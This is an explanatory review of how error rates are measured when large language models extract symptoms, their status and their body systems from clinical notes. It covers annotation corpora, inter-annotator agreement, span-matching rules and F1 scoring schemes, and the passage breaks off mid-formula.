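# Error rates of large language models extracting symptoms and findings from clinical notes: span errors and attribute errors

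## What is extracted from a clinical note

Clinical information extraction converts free text in medical records into structured data that a computer can search and count. In one common version of the task, a program reads what a doctor or nurse wrote about a patient and returns each symptom, sign or disease mentioned, along with whether the patient has it and where in the body it is. Early programs used dictionaries and hand-written rules, and later ones learned from notes that people had labeled. Many researchers now use large language models (LLMs), which are general-purpose systems that generate text in response to written instructions.

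LLMs make two broad kinds of mistake when extracting symptoms and findings from clinical notes. In a span error, the model misses a finding, invents one or marks the wrong words in the note. In an attribute error, it identifies the right finding but describes it wrongly, for instance by listing a symptom as present when the patient denied having it. The two error rates can differ widely for a single system, and comparing them requires care because what counts as an error depends on what the researchers wanted the system to return.

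### The parts of a note

A clinical note is a clinician's written account of an encounter with a patient. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, describes the widespread "SOAP" layout (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). The subjective part records what the patient reports, starting with the chief complaint (such as "chest pain") and then the history of present illness (HPI), a short narrative of how the problem started, where it is, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse.

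Next is the review of systems (ROS), in which the clinician asks about symptoms in each body system, including ones the patient may not have mentioned, and records both those the patient reports and those the patient denies. The *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the public insurance program Medicare, lists 14 systems: allergic/immunologic, cardiovascular, constitutional (general symptoms such as fever), ears/nose/mouth/throat, endocrine, eyes, gastrointestinal, genitourinary, hematologic/lymphatic, integumentary (mainly the skin), musculoskeletal, neurological, psychiatric and respiratory. CMS's payment rules probably help explain why so many ROS sections are long lists of symptoms the patient denied. Under the 2020 guide, the extent of the history helped determine the billing level of a visit,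 and a "complete" ROS had to cover at least ten systems. Under CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), the history no longer affects the visit level, and patients may supply it through a questionnaire that the clinician reviews.

Clinicians still write ROS lists even though the rule no longer applies, but not every ROS is a list. Nghiem, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition*, collected 24 general medicine notes with an ROS section. In half of them, the section had phrases like "Noncontributory" or "As per the HPI" in place of detail.

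The objective part of the note covers vital signs, the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. Strictly, a symptom is something the patient reports, such as stomach pain, and a sign is something the clinician observes, such as tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen. The assessment gives the diagnosis or possible diagnoses, and the plan sets out tests and treatment.

A symptom can appear in any of these places, and the mentions do not always agree. Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, extracted warning signs of colorectal cancer from the notes of younger adults and warn that a templated ROS can record a symptom as absent when the rest of the note supports it. After consulting a general internist, they instructed their model to follow the narrative whenever it conflicts with the template. Other mentions do not report a symptom. McMurry, Phelan and colleagues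 (2025), in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, give the example of a patient instruction, "Use albuterol inhaler as needed for difficulty breathing", which mentions a symptom but is not evidence that the patient has it today.

### Why coded data miss symptoms

Hospitals and clinics also keep a coded version of each visit. In the United States, the diagnosis codes come from the ICD-10-CM classification and go on every insurance claim. These codes are already structured, which raises the question of why anyone would also extract information from the notes.

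The classification does have codes for symptoms. The current rulebook, CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), covers them in its chapter on codes R00 to R99. But coders often have to leave them off. The coding specialist Wilcox quotes the official rule that signs and symptoms routinely associated with a disease should not be coded separately. For example, a patient with pneumonia usually gets a code for pneumonia but none for the cough. Wilcox also explains that record software may require a symptom code before a physician can order a test, and that the confirmed diagnosis should replace that code when the claim is finalized.

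*Moving Biosurveillance Beyond Coded Data Using AI for Symptom Detection* (2024) compares ICD-10 codes with a language-processing program that read the physicians' notes, using human chart review as the standard. Among encounters in which the patient had any COVID-19 symptom, the codes identified 30% and the program 93%. For fatigue, the figures were 3.1% and 90.6%. The codes were more often correct when they did flag an encounter, about 91% of the time against about 70% for the program.

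The gap between diagnosis codes and clinical notes also varies by place. McMurry and colleagues evaluated ICD-10 codes for 11 respiratory symptoms using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a method misses symptoms or reports false ones. The codes scored 45.1% at a Boston children's hospital and 26.9% across 21 emergency departments in Indiana. GPT-4, reading the notes, scored 91.4% in Boston and 94.0% in Indiana.

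The pattern is similar outside infectious disease. *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer* (2026) found abdominal bloating in the codes of 14 of 136 patients (10.3%) and in the free text of 70 (51.5%). An LLM read the free text, so some of those 70 may be errors, but 56 of them would have to be wrong for the count to fall to 14.

Codes also rarely record that a finding is absent. Coders have no routine way to record that a patient denied chest pain, for example, though notes often contain such denials. Among 2,000 Dutch primary care patients with lower respiratory tract infections, described in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (2026), the doctors recorded fever as present in 25.1% and as absent in 33.2%, and did not mention it for the rest. Coded data would leave fever blank for both of the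 last two groups, although the difference between them matters to a doctor judging how ill someone is.

### Entity, span and attribute

A short constructed text, in the style of an ROS, is enough to show what an extraction system should return:

> Positive for fevers and muscle or joint pain. Denies chest pain, cough or dizziness.

An *entity* is one symptom, sign or disease mentioned in a note. This text has five. The *span* of an entity is the exact stretch of text that names it. An *attribute* is a property of the entity. The two most important here are its *status* (whether the writer records it as present, absent, or something else, such as uncertain or belonging to a relative) and its *body system* (one of the 14 headings above).

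| Span | Status | Body system |
|---|---|---|
| fevers | present | constitutional |
| muscle or joint pain | present | musculoskeletal |
| chest pain | absent | cardiovascular |
| cough | absent | respiratory |
| dizziness | absent | neurological |

A span is a string of words at a particular position in the text. "Fevers" occupies characters 14 to 19, and a later occurrence of the word would be a second span. Where a span should start and stop is partly a matter of convention. The table treats "muscle or joint pain" as one entity. Another annotator might split it into muscle pain and joint pain, but "muscle pain" would then have no continuous span, because the two words are not next to each other in the text.

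The attributes come from outside the span. The status of "dizziness" depends on the word "Denies", which is five words earlier and also applies to two other entities. The body system is not in the text, so annotators and models have to supply it from medical knowledge. The answer is sometimes debatable. For example, CMS's guide has a sample ROS for a patient with earache in which dizziness and headache count as part of reviewing the ear.

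Extraction schemes differ in how much detail they record. Nghiem and colleagues attach three labels to each span: "problem" (a symptom or disease), status and body system. Under that scheme, the constructed text has 5 spans and 15 labels. The extraction prompt in *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) specifies only two lists, one of present manifestations and one of absent ones. The scheme in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) is much more detailed, with fields for a symptom's site, side of the body, timing and whether it is the main complaint.

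Some evaluations score labels for the whole note instead of spans. Hooman and colleagues fixed a list of seven findings and had a clinician label each one yes or no for each note. Their system must support each "yes" with evidence from the note, but the score depends on the yes or no. McMurry and colleagues likewise scored which of their 11 symptoms each note supported. A system scored this way loses no marks for returning "joint pain" where the annotator marked "muscle or joint pain", so its error rate is not directly comparable with one based on spans.

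### The usual steps

The pipeline of Nghiem and colleagues illustrates the process well because it separates the steps. First, a program finds the ROS section by matching its heading against SecTag, a catalog of headings that clinicians use. Any text this step cuts off is unavailable to the later steps. Second, an LLM lists the entities in the section, gives each a status, and returns them in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other software can read. Third, the LLM assigns each entity to a body system. This step has its own prompt because the models were less accurate with a single long prompt in early trials.

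The last step, called "attribution" in the paper but unrelated to attributes, links each entity back to the note. Suppose the model returns "joint and muscle pain" for the constructed text. That exact phrase does not occur there, so the program has to work out which stretch of text matches it. The program takes every run of consecutive words in the section, which for the 14 words of the constructed text makes 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 runs. A small language model turns each run, and the LLM's phrase, into a vector of 384 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The program then picks the run whose vector *b* has the highest cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), to the phrase's vector *a*. Ideally that run is "muscle or joint pain", but the program always picks one, even for a symptom that the model made up.

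Other pipelines have a narrower task. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) targets only heart and lung symptoms and signs that the patient has. One LLM module extracts candidates, a second matches them to ICD-10-CM codes R00 to R09, and a filter removes any entry containing a word such as "possible", "implied" or "no". Given the constructed text, a perfect system of this design would return nothing, since the patient denies both the chest pain and the cough and the other three entities are out of scope.

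### Labeling words and writing text

The linking step exists because of how LLMs work, and older systems did not need it. The dictionary-based programs MetaMap and cTAKES matched phrases in a note to entries in a medical vocabulary, and companion rules such as NegEx looked for negating words nearby. Taggers came next. Many were built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and others adapted to medical text as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT. A tagger labels every word in the note. In a common scheme, B marks the first word of an entity, I marks a word that continues it, and O marks a word outside any entity. The first sentence of the constructed text, "Positive for fevers and muscle or joint pain", should be labeled O O B O B I I I.

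A tagger can put these labels in the wrong places, for example by ending a span too early or missing "fevers" altogether. But because it only labels the note's own words, whatever it returns is text from the note at a known position.

An LLM generates the text of its answer, so it may change the note's wording. Nghiem and colleagues saw "fevers" become "fever" and "concerns about her skin" become "skin concerns". Neither change would matter to a clinician. Scoring that requires the note's exact words counts both as errors, while scoring that accepts overlapping text may count them as correct. An LLM may also reorder words, merge two findings or write down a symptom that appears nowhere in the note.

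What researchers get in exchange is convenience. A tagger needs training on notes that people have labeled word by word, which is slow and expensive. With an LLM there are three options, and the terms for them come up constantly in this literature:

- *Zero-shot* use means giving the model instructions and the note, with no worked examples.
- *Few-shot* use adds a handful of examples to the instructions, such as an ROS line together with the correct list of entities. The model itself does not change.
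- *Fine-tuning* means further training on labeled examples, which does change the model's internal parameters. BERT-based taggers normally need it, and LLMs can have it too.

Nghiem and colleagues used few-shot prompts, partly to show the models the desired output format. McMurry and colleagues used zero-shot prompts and tested five on each of four models, ranging from a bare instruction to act as a chart reviewer to a full set of synonyms and inclusion and exclusion rules. More instruction did not reliably improve results. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best with the bare instruction, while GPT-4 did best with the prompt that had inclusion criteria.

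LLMs do not necessarily make fewer errors than taggers on every kind of note. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (2025) reports a case where the older method did better. Zero-shot models have improved quickly since, so that ranking may not hold today.

### Who uses the output

Clinicians are the most obvious users of extracted symptoms. Nghiem and colleagues cite estimates that US physicians spend 17% to 43% of their time on documentation in electronic records, and they present their pipeline as a way to reduce that. Coders could use extracted symptoms as a first draft of the codes for a visit, the use closest to the work of Bai and colleagues. Public health agencies want symptom counts for surveillance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, tested models on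 chief complaints from a citywide health platform in Wuhan to help monitor intestinal infections. Researchers use the output as data. The Dutch group wants symptoms as inputs to a model that predicts hospitalization or death, and *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (2025) groups hospital patients with possible infections by the symptoms an LLM found in their admission notes. For a surveillance team counting coughs, it matters little whether the system returns "cough" or "coughing", but the count will be wrong if "denies cough" is recorded as a cough. A clinician checking the output against the note also needs the span to be right.

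## Preparing annotated notes to test against

Before anyone can count a system's errors, people have to mark the right answers in a set of notes. Papers often call these reference annotations a "gold standard", though they contain mistakes too. Most teams follow roughly the same steps: they choose notes, write guidelines, have two people annotate separately, measure how much the two agree, and settle the differences, usually with a clinician deciding the hard cases.

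### Choosing the notes

Ideally, the test notes are real notes from hospitals and clinics, like the ones the system will later read. Privacy rules make real notes hard to share, so many researchers have relied on a few de-identified collections.

The 2010 i2b2/VA corpus comes from a contest that i2b2, a US research program in medical informatics, ran with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). According to *Evaluating the Effects of Noninteractive and Machine-Assisted Interactive Manual Clinical Text Annotation* (South, 2014), the organizers built it from 826 discharge summaries and progress notes from three US hospital systems. Annotators marked every medical problem, treatment and test. They also gave each problem one of six statuses: present, absent, possible, conditional (occurring only in certain circumstances, such as when climbing stairs), hypothetical, or associated with someone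 other than the patient.

According to PhysioNet, a repository of medical data, the Shared Annotated Resources (ShARe) corpus consists of notes from the MIMIC-II database in which each disorder has a span, a code from a medical terminology and eight further attributes. Pradhan, Elhadad and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 7*, used it for a contest in finding and coding disorders. The 2015 contest also tested attributes. In one subtask the programs received the correct disorder spans, and in the other they had to find the spans themselves. Comparing a program's results on the two subtasks shows how much of its attribute error comes from its span errors.

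Researchers who want either corpus must sign a data use agreement, and PhysioNet also requires a course on research with human subjects. MTSamples, a public website of sample medical reports for transcriptionists, has neither requirement. Anyone can download the reports, print excerpts in a paper and publish annotations next to the text, so other groups can check the work line by line.

MTSamples has two drawbacks as a test set. Its reports are transcription samples rather than notes from a hospital's live record system, so they probably have less of the clutter that makes real notes hard to read. *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information* (South, Shen and colleagues, 2009) shows an example of this clutter, a VA nursing template in which "Diarrhea" means something only because of the "[X]" in front of it. The site is also open to the web,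 so LLM developers may have trained their models on it. Training on a report would not teach a model the annotator's labels, but the model might still do better on familiar text than on a new note.

The choice of records within a hospital also matters. Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026), in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, annotated falls, delirium and ten other conditions in 2,040 Scottish documents. They deliberately included patients with hospital stays coded for falls or delirium, but 95% of the sentences still contained nothing to annotate. Copied text is also a problem, because a single mistake in a repeated paragraph counts several times. Mata, Pachón and colleagues (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization of Language Models for Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, removed duplicates, near-duplicates and empty records, which reduced their set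 of Spanish documents from 30,367 to 15,304.

### Writing the guidelines

Annotators need rules for cases where two sensible people would mark different things, such as "muscle or joint pain" in the constructed text. Guellil and colleagues split findings when each would count alone, so "confused and agitated" becomes two mentions of delirium. They also allow spans with gaps, so "muscle or joint pain" can be marked as "muscle … pain" and "joint pain". ShARe also has spans with gaps, such as "left atrium...dilated", an example from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

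Splitting "muscle or joint pain" into "muscle … pain" and "joint pain" suits anyone who wants to count joint pain. The argument for keeping it as one entity is mostly practical, because common taggers cannot handle gaps or overlaps. To train theirs, Guellil and colleagues had to replace each broken span with the shortest unbroken one that covered it, and then merge overlapping spans. This would turn the two entities back into "muscle or joint pain".

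Modifiers are another source of disagreement. There are at least four ways to treat "severe chest pain":

- The whole phrase is the span. The Japanese contest MedNLP-2 follows this rule, and marks "mild retinal vasculitis" as a single unit.
- The span is "chest pain" and the modifier drops out. This is close to the rule in NaCTeM's *Curation of COPD Phenotypes*, which excludes modifiers that are not part of a disease's name.
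- "Severe" is a separate entity, as in the Spanish project behind *Hybrid natural language processing tool for semantic annotation of medical texts*.
- The span is "chest pain" and "severe" goes into a severity attribute. CLEF eHealth's *Task 2* has such an attribute among the ten it attaches to each ShARe disorder.

The last option keeps the most information and leaves a short span that is easy to match, but it adds a field that annotators must fill in and may disagree about. Even an article can affect matching. *Precursor-induced conditional random fields* includes the span "the BUN" (a blood test) among its i2b2-style examples, and a model that returned "BUN" would fail an exact match. Whichever rule the team picks, the model's instructions should include it too, or evaluators will count differences in convention as errors.

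Implied findings are harder to annotate. Guellil and colleagues count a good appetite and steady weight as "weight loss, absent", and treat supplements after a dietitian's review as a sign of malnutrition. A clinician would draw the same conclusions, but the more inference the rules allow, the more the label depends on the annotator. Their annotators could tick a "low confidence" box when the evidence was weak. Guidelines for ROS sections also need a rule for "Noncontributory", which might mean that the patient denied everything or that nobody recorded the answers.

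### Annotating twice

Two people then annotate the same notes independently, which is expensive. The i2b2/VA organizers paid for 1,378 hours of work, more than an hour and a half per document. Many teams therefore double-annotate only the notes they will test on. Guellil and colleagues double-annotated 50 pilot documents and 409 test documents, and one annotator did the rest, which they used for training and tuning.

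Annotators also take time to learn the rules. The i2b2/VA annotators got better at marking concepts over their first 10 batches of documents, and their performance on status leveled off after about 15. Some of them told South that they never stopped learning. Notes annotated in the first weeks of a project are probably worth rechecking.

To save time, some teams have a program mark the text before people correct it. South warns that a poor program slows annotators down and that a very good one makes them too trusting, which biases the reference. For the French corpus in *From annotation to adaptation*, programs marked the clinical findings, and annotators added time expressions around them without changing the findings. This is reasonable for studying timing but would not work for measuring span errors, because any finding the program missed would also be missing from the reference. Using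 an LLM to pre-annotate the notes it will be tested on has a similar problem.

### Measuring agreement

If two trained people cannot agree on an answer, it makes little sense to mark a model wrong for choosing one of theirs. The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two gave the same label, but that share looks good whenever one label is very common. Mata and colleagues had two specialists in medical documentation decide whether each document showed a certain type of heart failure:

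| | B: present | B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **A: present** | 700 | 195 |
| **A: absent** | 499 | 13,910 |

They agreed on 14,610 of 15,304 documents, or 95.5%. Most documents had no sign of the condition, though, so two people who wrote "absent" nearly every time would also agree a lot. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each label. Annotator A chose "present" for 5.85% of documents and B for 7.83%, so *p*ₑ = 0.0585 × 0.0783 + 0.9415 × 0.9217 = 0.8723. Kappa is then (0.9547 − 0.8723) / (1 − 0.8723) ≈ 0.645, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

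Calculating kappa requires the number of items that both annotators marked "absent". Span annotation has no such number. A 600-word note contains 180,300 runs of consecutive words, and it would be odd to count every run that neither annotator marked, such as "for fevers and", as an agreement. One could count single words or whole phrases instead, but each choice gives a different kappa.

For spans, then, researchers usually report an F-score between the two annotators:

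F = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + non-matches)

A non-match is a span that only one annotator marked. The F-score is the same whichever annotator is treated as the reference because, as *RLIMS-P* explains, swapping them only swaps precision and recall. Evaluators usually score systems with an F-score too, so the human and machine figures are on the same scale.

Kappa approaches the F-score as the number of negatives grows, as Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed out in 2005. For the heart failure counts, F is 1,400 / 2,094 = 0.669 and kappa is 0.645. If the bottom right cell held a million documents instead of 13,910, kappa would be 0.668. The manual for GATE, a text-analysis toolkit, cites Hripcsak and Rothschild when it advises against kappa for entity annotation. *F-measure* (2025) presents the F-score as a way to compare two raters when the number of negatives they share is unknown.

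Differences in annotation conventions can lower this score quickly. Suppose one annotator marks the five entities in the constructed text and the other splits one of them, "muscle or joint pain", in two. They have four exact matches and three non-matches, so F is 8/11, or 0.73, even though both understood the text the same way.

Kappa still works for many attributes, because annotators choose a status from a short fixed list. South and colleagues used both measures on 316 VA notes about bowel disease. Their two clinicians agreed with an F-score of 0.83 on diagnoses and 0.61 on signs and symptoms, and with a kappa of 0.67 on negation. Symptoms seem harder to annotate than diagnoses, probably because clinicians describe them in more varied words.

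The i2b2/VA figures are from 2010 but are still useful for comparison. They measure agreement between annotators before any review:

| What the annotators marked | Agreement (F) |
|---|---|
| Problem, identical span | 0.84 |
| Problem, overlapping span | 0.91 |
| Status: absent | 0.94 |
| Status: present | 0.90 |
| Status: possible | 0.61 |
| Status: conditional | 0.46 |

The status rows leave out problems that only one annotator marked. Annotators agreed very well on plain denials and poorly on anything uncertain. Guellil and colleagues found much the same. On their test documents, agreement was 0.823 for syndromes alone and 0.820 with negation added, but fell to 0.721 with all attributes, such as "suspected" and "history of". Agreement with all attributes had been 0.630 in the pilot, so their guidelines did improve with use.

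Loose matching raises agreement between human annotators as well as model scores. In the Portuguese corpus *SemClinBr*, agreement was 0.71 when annotators had to choose the same span and category, and 0.83 when overlapping spans were enough.

The programs in the 2010 contest averaged an F-score of 74% on exact concepts and 86% on status, according to MIT CSAIL (2012). Those systems are long out of date, so South's figures for people are a better comparison for an LLM today. When first-pass annotators were scored against the final reference as programs would be, they found 83% of the problems with the exact span and 92% with an overlapping one. These figures are probably too high, because the final reference was developed from the annotators' own work.

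### Settling disagreements

The easiest way to settle a disagreement between two annotators is to have a third person break the tie. Tie-breaking can't recover a finding that both annotators missed, so the i2b2/VA organizers also let their adjudicators add and correct annotations. Another reviewer then checked each document for one thing at a time, such as status or span, and finally a program checked for spans that broke the rules.

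South and colleagues wrote rules that a program could apply. If two spans overlapped, it kept the shorter one. If only one clinician had marked a finding, it kept the finding. If two clinicians differed on an attribute, it used the senior physician's value. This is fast and consistent, but it settles some spans without anyone judging which is better. For example, it would always choose "chest pain" over "severe chest pain".

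Clinicians do not have to do all the annotating. South cites earlier work in which trained lay people matched clinicians on some tasks, and the i2b2/VA organizers paired lay annotators with clinicians. Someone with medical training should still decide the cases that turn on medical knowledge, many of which involve body systems. In the heart failure study, a cardiologist settled all 694 disagreements between two specialists and ruled that the condition was present in 440 of them, so the usual reason for a disagreement was that one specialist had overlooked something. The cardiologist did not review the 13,910 documents that both had marked "absent", and some of those labels may be wrong too.

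### Errors in the reference annotations

Even careful annotators make mistakes. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (Klusty, Solie and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM with expert annotations for 100 patients. In a small set of cases, the LLM seemed to have invented a diagnosis or event, but expert review found that it was in the records and the annotators had missed it. Only 10% of the charts had received a second review.

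Data from routine work are likely to be worse, because nobody entered them with a test in mind. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used values that staff had entered in a prostate cancer database. When a medical physicist checked the entries for the ten test patients, about 7.5% needed correcting. For 24 of the other 90 patients, the date of one baseline assessment was blank, though the assessment was in the note for 23 of them.

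Sometimes an annotator's label is clinically sound but does not follow the guidelines. In the heart failure study, one document described an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. The reference labeled it positive, but the guidelines did not count those findings as enough on their own. All three models the researchers examined labeled it negative, as the guidelines required, and were marked wrong.

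Reference errors can push a measured error rate up or down. Take a yes/no label, and suppose the system is wrong on a share *e* of items and the reference on a share *r*. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on a share

*m* = *e*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *e*)

As systems improve, mistakes in the reference annotations account for a larger share of the measured error. If the reference is wrong 5% of the time, a system with a true error rate of 10% has a measured rate of 14%. A system with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of 6.8%, and most of its apparent errors are mistakes in the reference. A perfect system would have a measured error rate of 5%.

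Mistakes in the reference annotations and in the system's output may well be related, since a confusing sentence can mislead both a person and a model. Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time and the reference 5% of the time. If the system repeated every mistake in the reference, it would appear to be wrong only 5% of the time.

This is a reason to be careful with the common practice of having experts re-read only the cases where the system and the reference disagree. The experts will find reference errors that counted against the system, as Klusty and colleagues did, but never errors that the system also made, so the corrected error rate can only go down. Nachbar and colleagues had every test value checked, whether or not the LLM agreed with it, which takes longer but can catch both kinds of error. If there is no time for that, experts can re-read a random sample that includes cases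 of agreement.

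## Matching the output to the annotations and counting errors

With the reference annotations in hand, an evaluator compares them with what the system returned. Suppose a model reads the constructed text ("Positive for fevers and muscle or joint pain. Denies chest pain, cough or dizziness.") and returns six entities, each with the correct body system:

| Annotated | Returned |
|---|---|
| fevers, present | fever, present |
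| muscle or joint pain, present | muscle pain, present; joint pain, present |
| chest pain, absent | chest pain, absent |
| cough, absent | cough, present |
| dizziness, absent | – |
| – | headache, absent |

A clinician checking this output would object that the patient denied the cough, that the dizziness is missing, and that the headache is not in the note. The other differences are in wording, though a strict reader could add that "muscle or joint pain" does not mean the patient has both. Yet the output's F1 score can range from 0.18 to 0.82, depending on the evaluator's rules, and its span error rate is 100%.

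### Exact and relaxed matches

An *exact match* is a returned entity whose span is identical to the annotated one, such as "chest pain" and "cough". A *relaxed match* only has to overlap the annotated span, so "fever" can match "fevers". A *boundary error* occurs when the spans overlap but are not identical. A *missed entity* (false negative) is an annotated entity with no counterpart in the output, such as the dizziness. A *spurious entity* (false positive) is a returned entity with no counterpart in the annotations, such as the headache. Only some papers include exact matches when they count relaxed ones.

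Three scores follow from the number of matches:

precision = matches / entities returned

recall = matches / entities annotated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × matches / (returned + annotated)

If we ignore status for now, the output has two exact matches. Precision is 2/6, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 4/11, or 0.36. Relaxed matching adds "fever" and one of the two pains, which makes four matches and raises F1 to 8/11, or 0.73.

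Researchers also disagree about how much overlap is enough. *CardioLM* (2026), which tests small language models on cardiology text, accepts any shared character if the entity type is right. Under that rule, "pain" would match "muscle or joint pain". Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, require the shared words to make up at least half of all the words that appear in either span. "Joint pain" would match, with two of the four words, but "pain" would not. They trained a tagger to find medical decisions in discharge summaries, and it found 48% of them by exact match and 71% by overlap, so nearly half of the misses under exact matching were boundary errors.

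LLMs usually return the extracted text without its position in the note, which complicates matching. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares only the words and accepts a relaxed match if one string contains the other. By this rule "fever" matches "fevers" and "joint pain" matches "muscle or joint pain", but "muscle pain" does not match "muscle or joint pain" because its words are not adjacent there. The study also treats an answer with no recoverable list as empty, so such a formatting failure counts as missing every entity in that text.

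Overlap rules cannot match synonyms such as "dyspnea" and "shortness of breath", which have no words in common. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025), on extracting the details that clinicians ask about a symptom, therefore adds a score for similarity of meaning, based on either a language model's word vectors or an LLM's judgment. LLMs did poorly on a deliberately hard test case during development of the judge's instructions. Evaluators should check a sample of such a judge's decisions by hand, because it can make errors.

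Nejadgholi, Fraser and De Bruijn (2020), in *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems*, asked a medical doctor to judge 5,296 cases in which a tagger gave the right label to a span that overlapped the annotated one but didn't match it exactly. The doctor accepted 70% of the spans, partly accepted 21% because something important was missing ("injury" for "injury of lung"), and rejected 9%. In almost 40% of the cases, the doctor found the tagger's span more complete than the annotated one. Relaxed matching, which gives all of these spans full credit, was therefore closer to the doctor's view than exact matching, which gives them none. These are one doctor's judgments of a BERT-based tagger on research abstracts, and the shares could be different for an LLM on clinical notes.

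They also found that better taggers made relatively more errors of this kind. That makes sense, since once a system stops missing entities, most of its remaining errors are in the boundaries. The pattern seems to hold for LLMs, at least on scientific papers. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports that looser matching raises scores most in open-ended extraction, where models often find the right information but add detail, compress the wording or divide it up differently.

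### One match or several

The relaxed F1 of 0.73 depends on *one-to-one* matching, in which each annotated entity can match only one returned entity. "Muscle or joint pain" matches one of the two returned pain entities, and the other counts as spurious. If the evaluator lets both match, precision rises to 5/6, recall stays at 4/5 and F1 becomes 0.82.

Both rules are defensible. One-to-one matching prevents a system from returning "pain", "joint" and "joint pain" and getting credit for all three, but it also penalizes a system for splitting a phrase that another team's guidelines would tell annotators to split. One compromise is a metric in *Mycelium* (2026), a study of ways to detect unsupported statements in text, which allows one annotated span to match several returned spans and deducts one character of credit for each extra span.

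Under one-to-one matching, the order of pairing can matter. Suppose the annotations are "joint pain" and "pain in the left knee", and the system returns "pain" and then "joint pain". A program that works through the output in order might pair "pain" with the annotation "joint pain", which leaves the system's "joint pain" with nothing to match. Pairing exact matches first avoids this.

A note may mention a cough in the HPI and again in the ROS, so an evaluation must either merge repeated mentions or count each one. The Japanese study merged mentions with the same text and label, which reduced 15,119 annotated mentions to 12,919, and it reports a supplementary score that keeps the repeats. Merging is reasonable when the goal is a list of the patient's symptoms, but it hides some errors, because a system that finds the cough in the HPI and misses it in the ROS still gets full credit.

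### Whether a boundary error counts once or twice

If a model extracts "fever" where the annotation is "fevers", exact matching counts both a spurious entity and a missed one. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which is about extracting passages from research papers, gives this double counting as a reason to score overlapping words instead of whole spans.

Complaints about this go back at least to *Doing Named Entity Recognition?* (Manning, 2006), a blog post that urged researchers not to optimize their systems for F1. Leaving out an uncertain entity lowers exact F1 less than getting it nearly right. If the model had not returned "fever", its exact F1 would have risen from 0.36 to 0.40. If it had also left out the muscle pain and joint pain, F1 would have been 0.50, and the record would have contained none of the symptoms that the patient reported. Choosing a prompt or a model by exact F1 may therefore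 favor one that leaves out uncertain entities.

In *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, Ortmann (2022) proposes counting each boundary error once, as half a missed entity and half a spurious one. Like the formula for agreement between annotators, F1 depends only on the numbers of matches and errors.

The usual method counts seven errors in the constructed output: four unmatched returned entities and three unmatched annotated ones. Ortmann's method counts five: three boundary errors, one missed entity and one spurious entity. F1 rises to 4/9 (0.44) and stays there if the model leaves out "fever". For a German program that finds the names of people and places, switching to Ortmann's method raised F1 from 85.05% to 88.80%.

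To give some credit for near misses, Ortmann suggests counting a boundary error as half a match where that suits the application. The constructed output would then have an F1 of 0.67, and leaving out "fever" would lower it to 0.60. This seems the most sensible behavior of the three for extracting symptoms, although the size of the credit is arbitrary.

### The four SemEval-2013 schemes

The calculations so far have ignored status, so "cough" has counted as a match even though the model recorded the opposite of the patient's answer. A well-known set of rules handles spans and labels together. Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo (2013) used it in *SemEval-2013 Task 9*, a contest in finding drug names and sorting them into four types, such as brand names and drug groups, and scored every entry in four ways. The table applies their four schemes to the constructed output, using one-to-one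 matching and replacing drug type with status.

| Scheme | What has to be right | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | identical span and right status | 1 (chest pain) | 0.18 |
| Exact | identical span, any status | 2 (chest pain, cough) | 0.36 |
| Partial | overlapping span, any status | 2 exact + 2 halves = 3 | 0.55 |
| Type | overlapping span and right status | 3 (chest pain, fever, one pain) | 0.55 |

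The half credit in the partial scheme comes from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), an older series of contests for programs that filled in forms from news articles. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, by Chinchor and Sundheim, describes the fifth contest, held in 1993.

The best drug-name entry scored 0.715 on strict, 0.833 on exact, 0.856 on partial and 0.748 on type. The gap between the strict and exact scores means the program often found the right words but gave them the wrong type. The ranking of entries also depended on the scheme. An entry from the University of Turku ranked seventh on the strict score but had the highest type score, 0.777.

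A wrong status can also be counted as one error or two. *NER Evaluation*, a free program that implements the four schemes, counts an entity with the wrong type as one error. According to its documentation, one could also count the returned entity as spurious.

### Error rates and their denominators

An F1 of 0.36 does not mean that 64% of something is wrong. Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures for Information Extraction*, worked out what 1 − F1 measures. Let *C* be the number of correct items, *S* the substitutions (items that the system returned in the wrong form), *D* the deletions (missed items) and *I* the insertions (spurious items). Then

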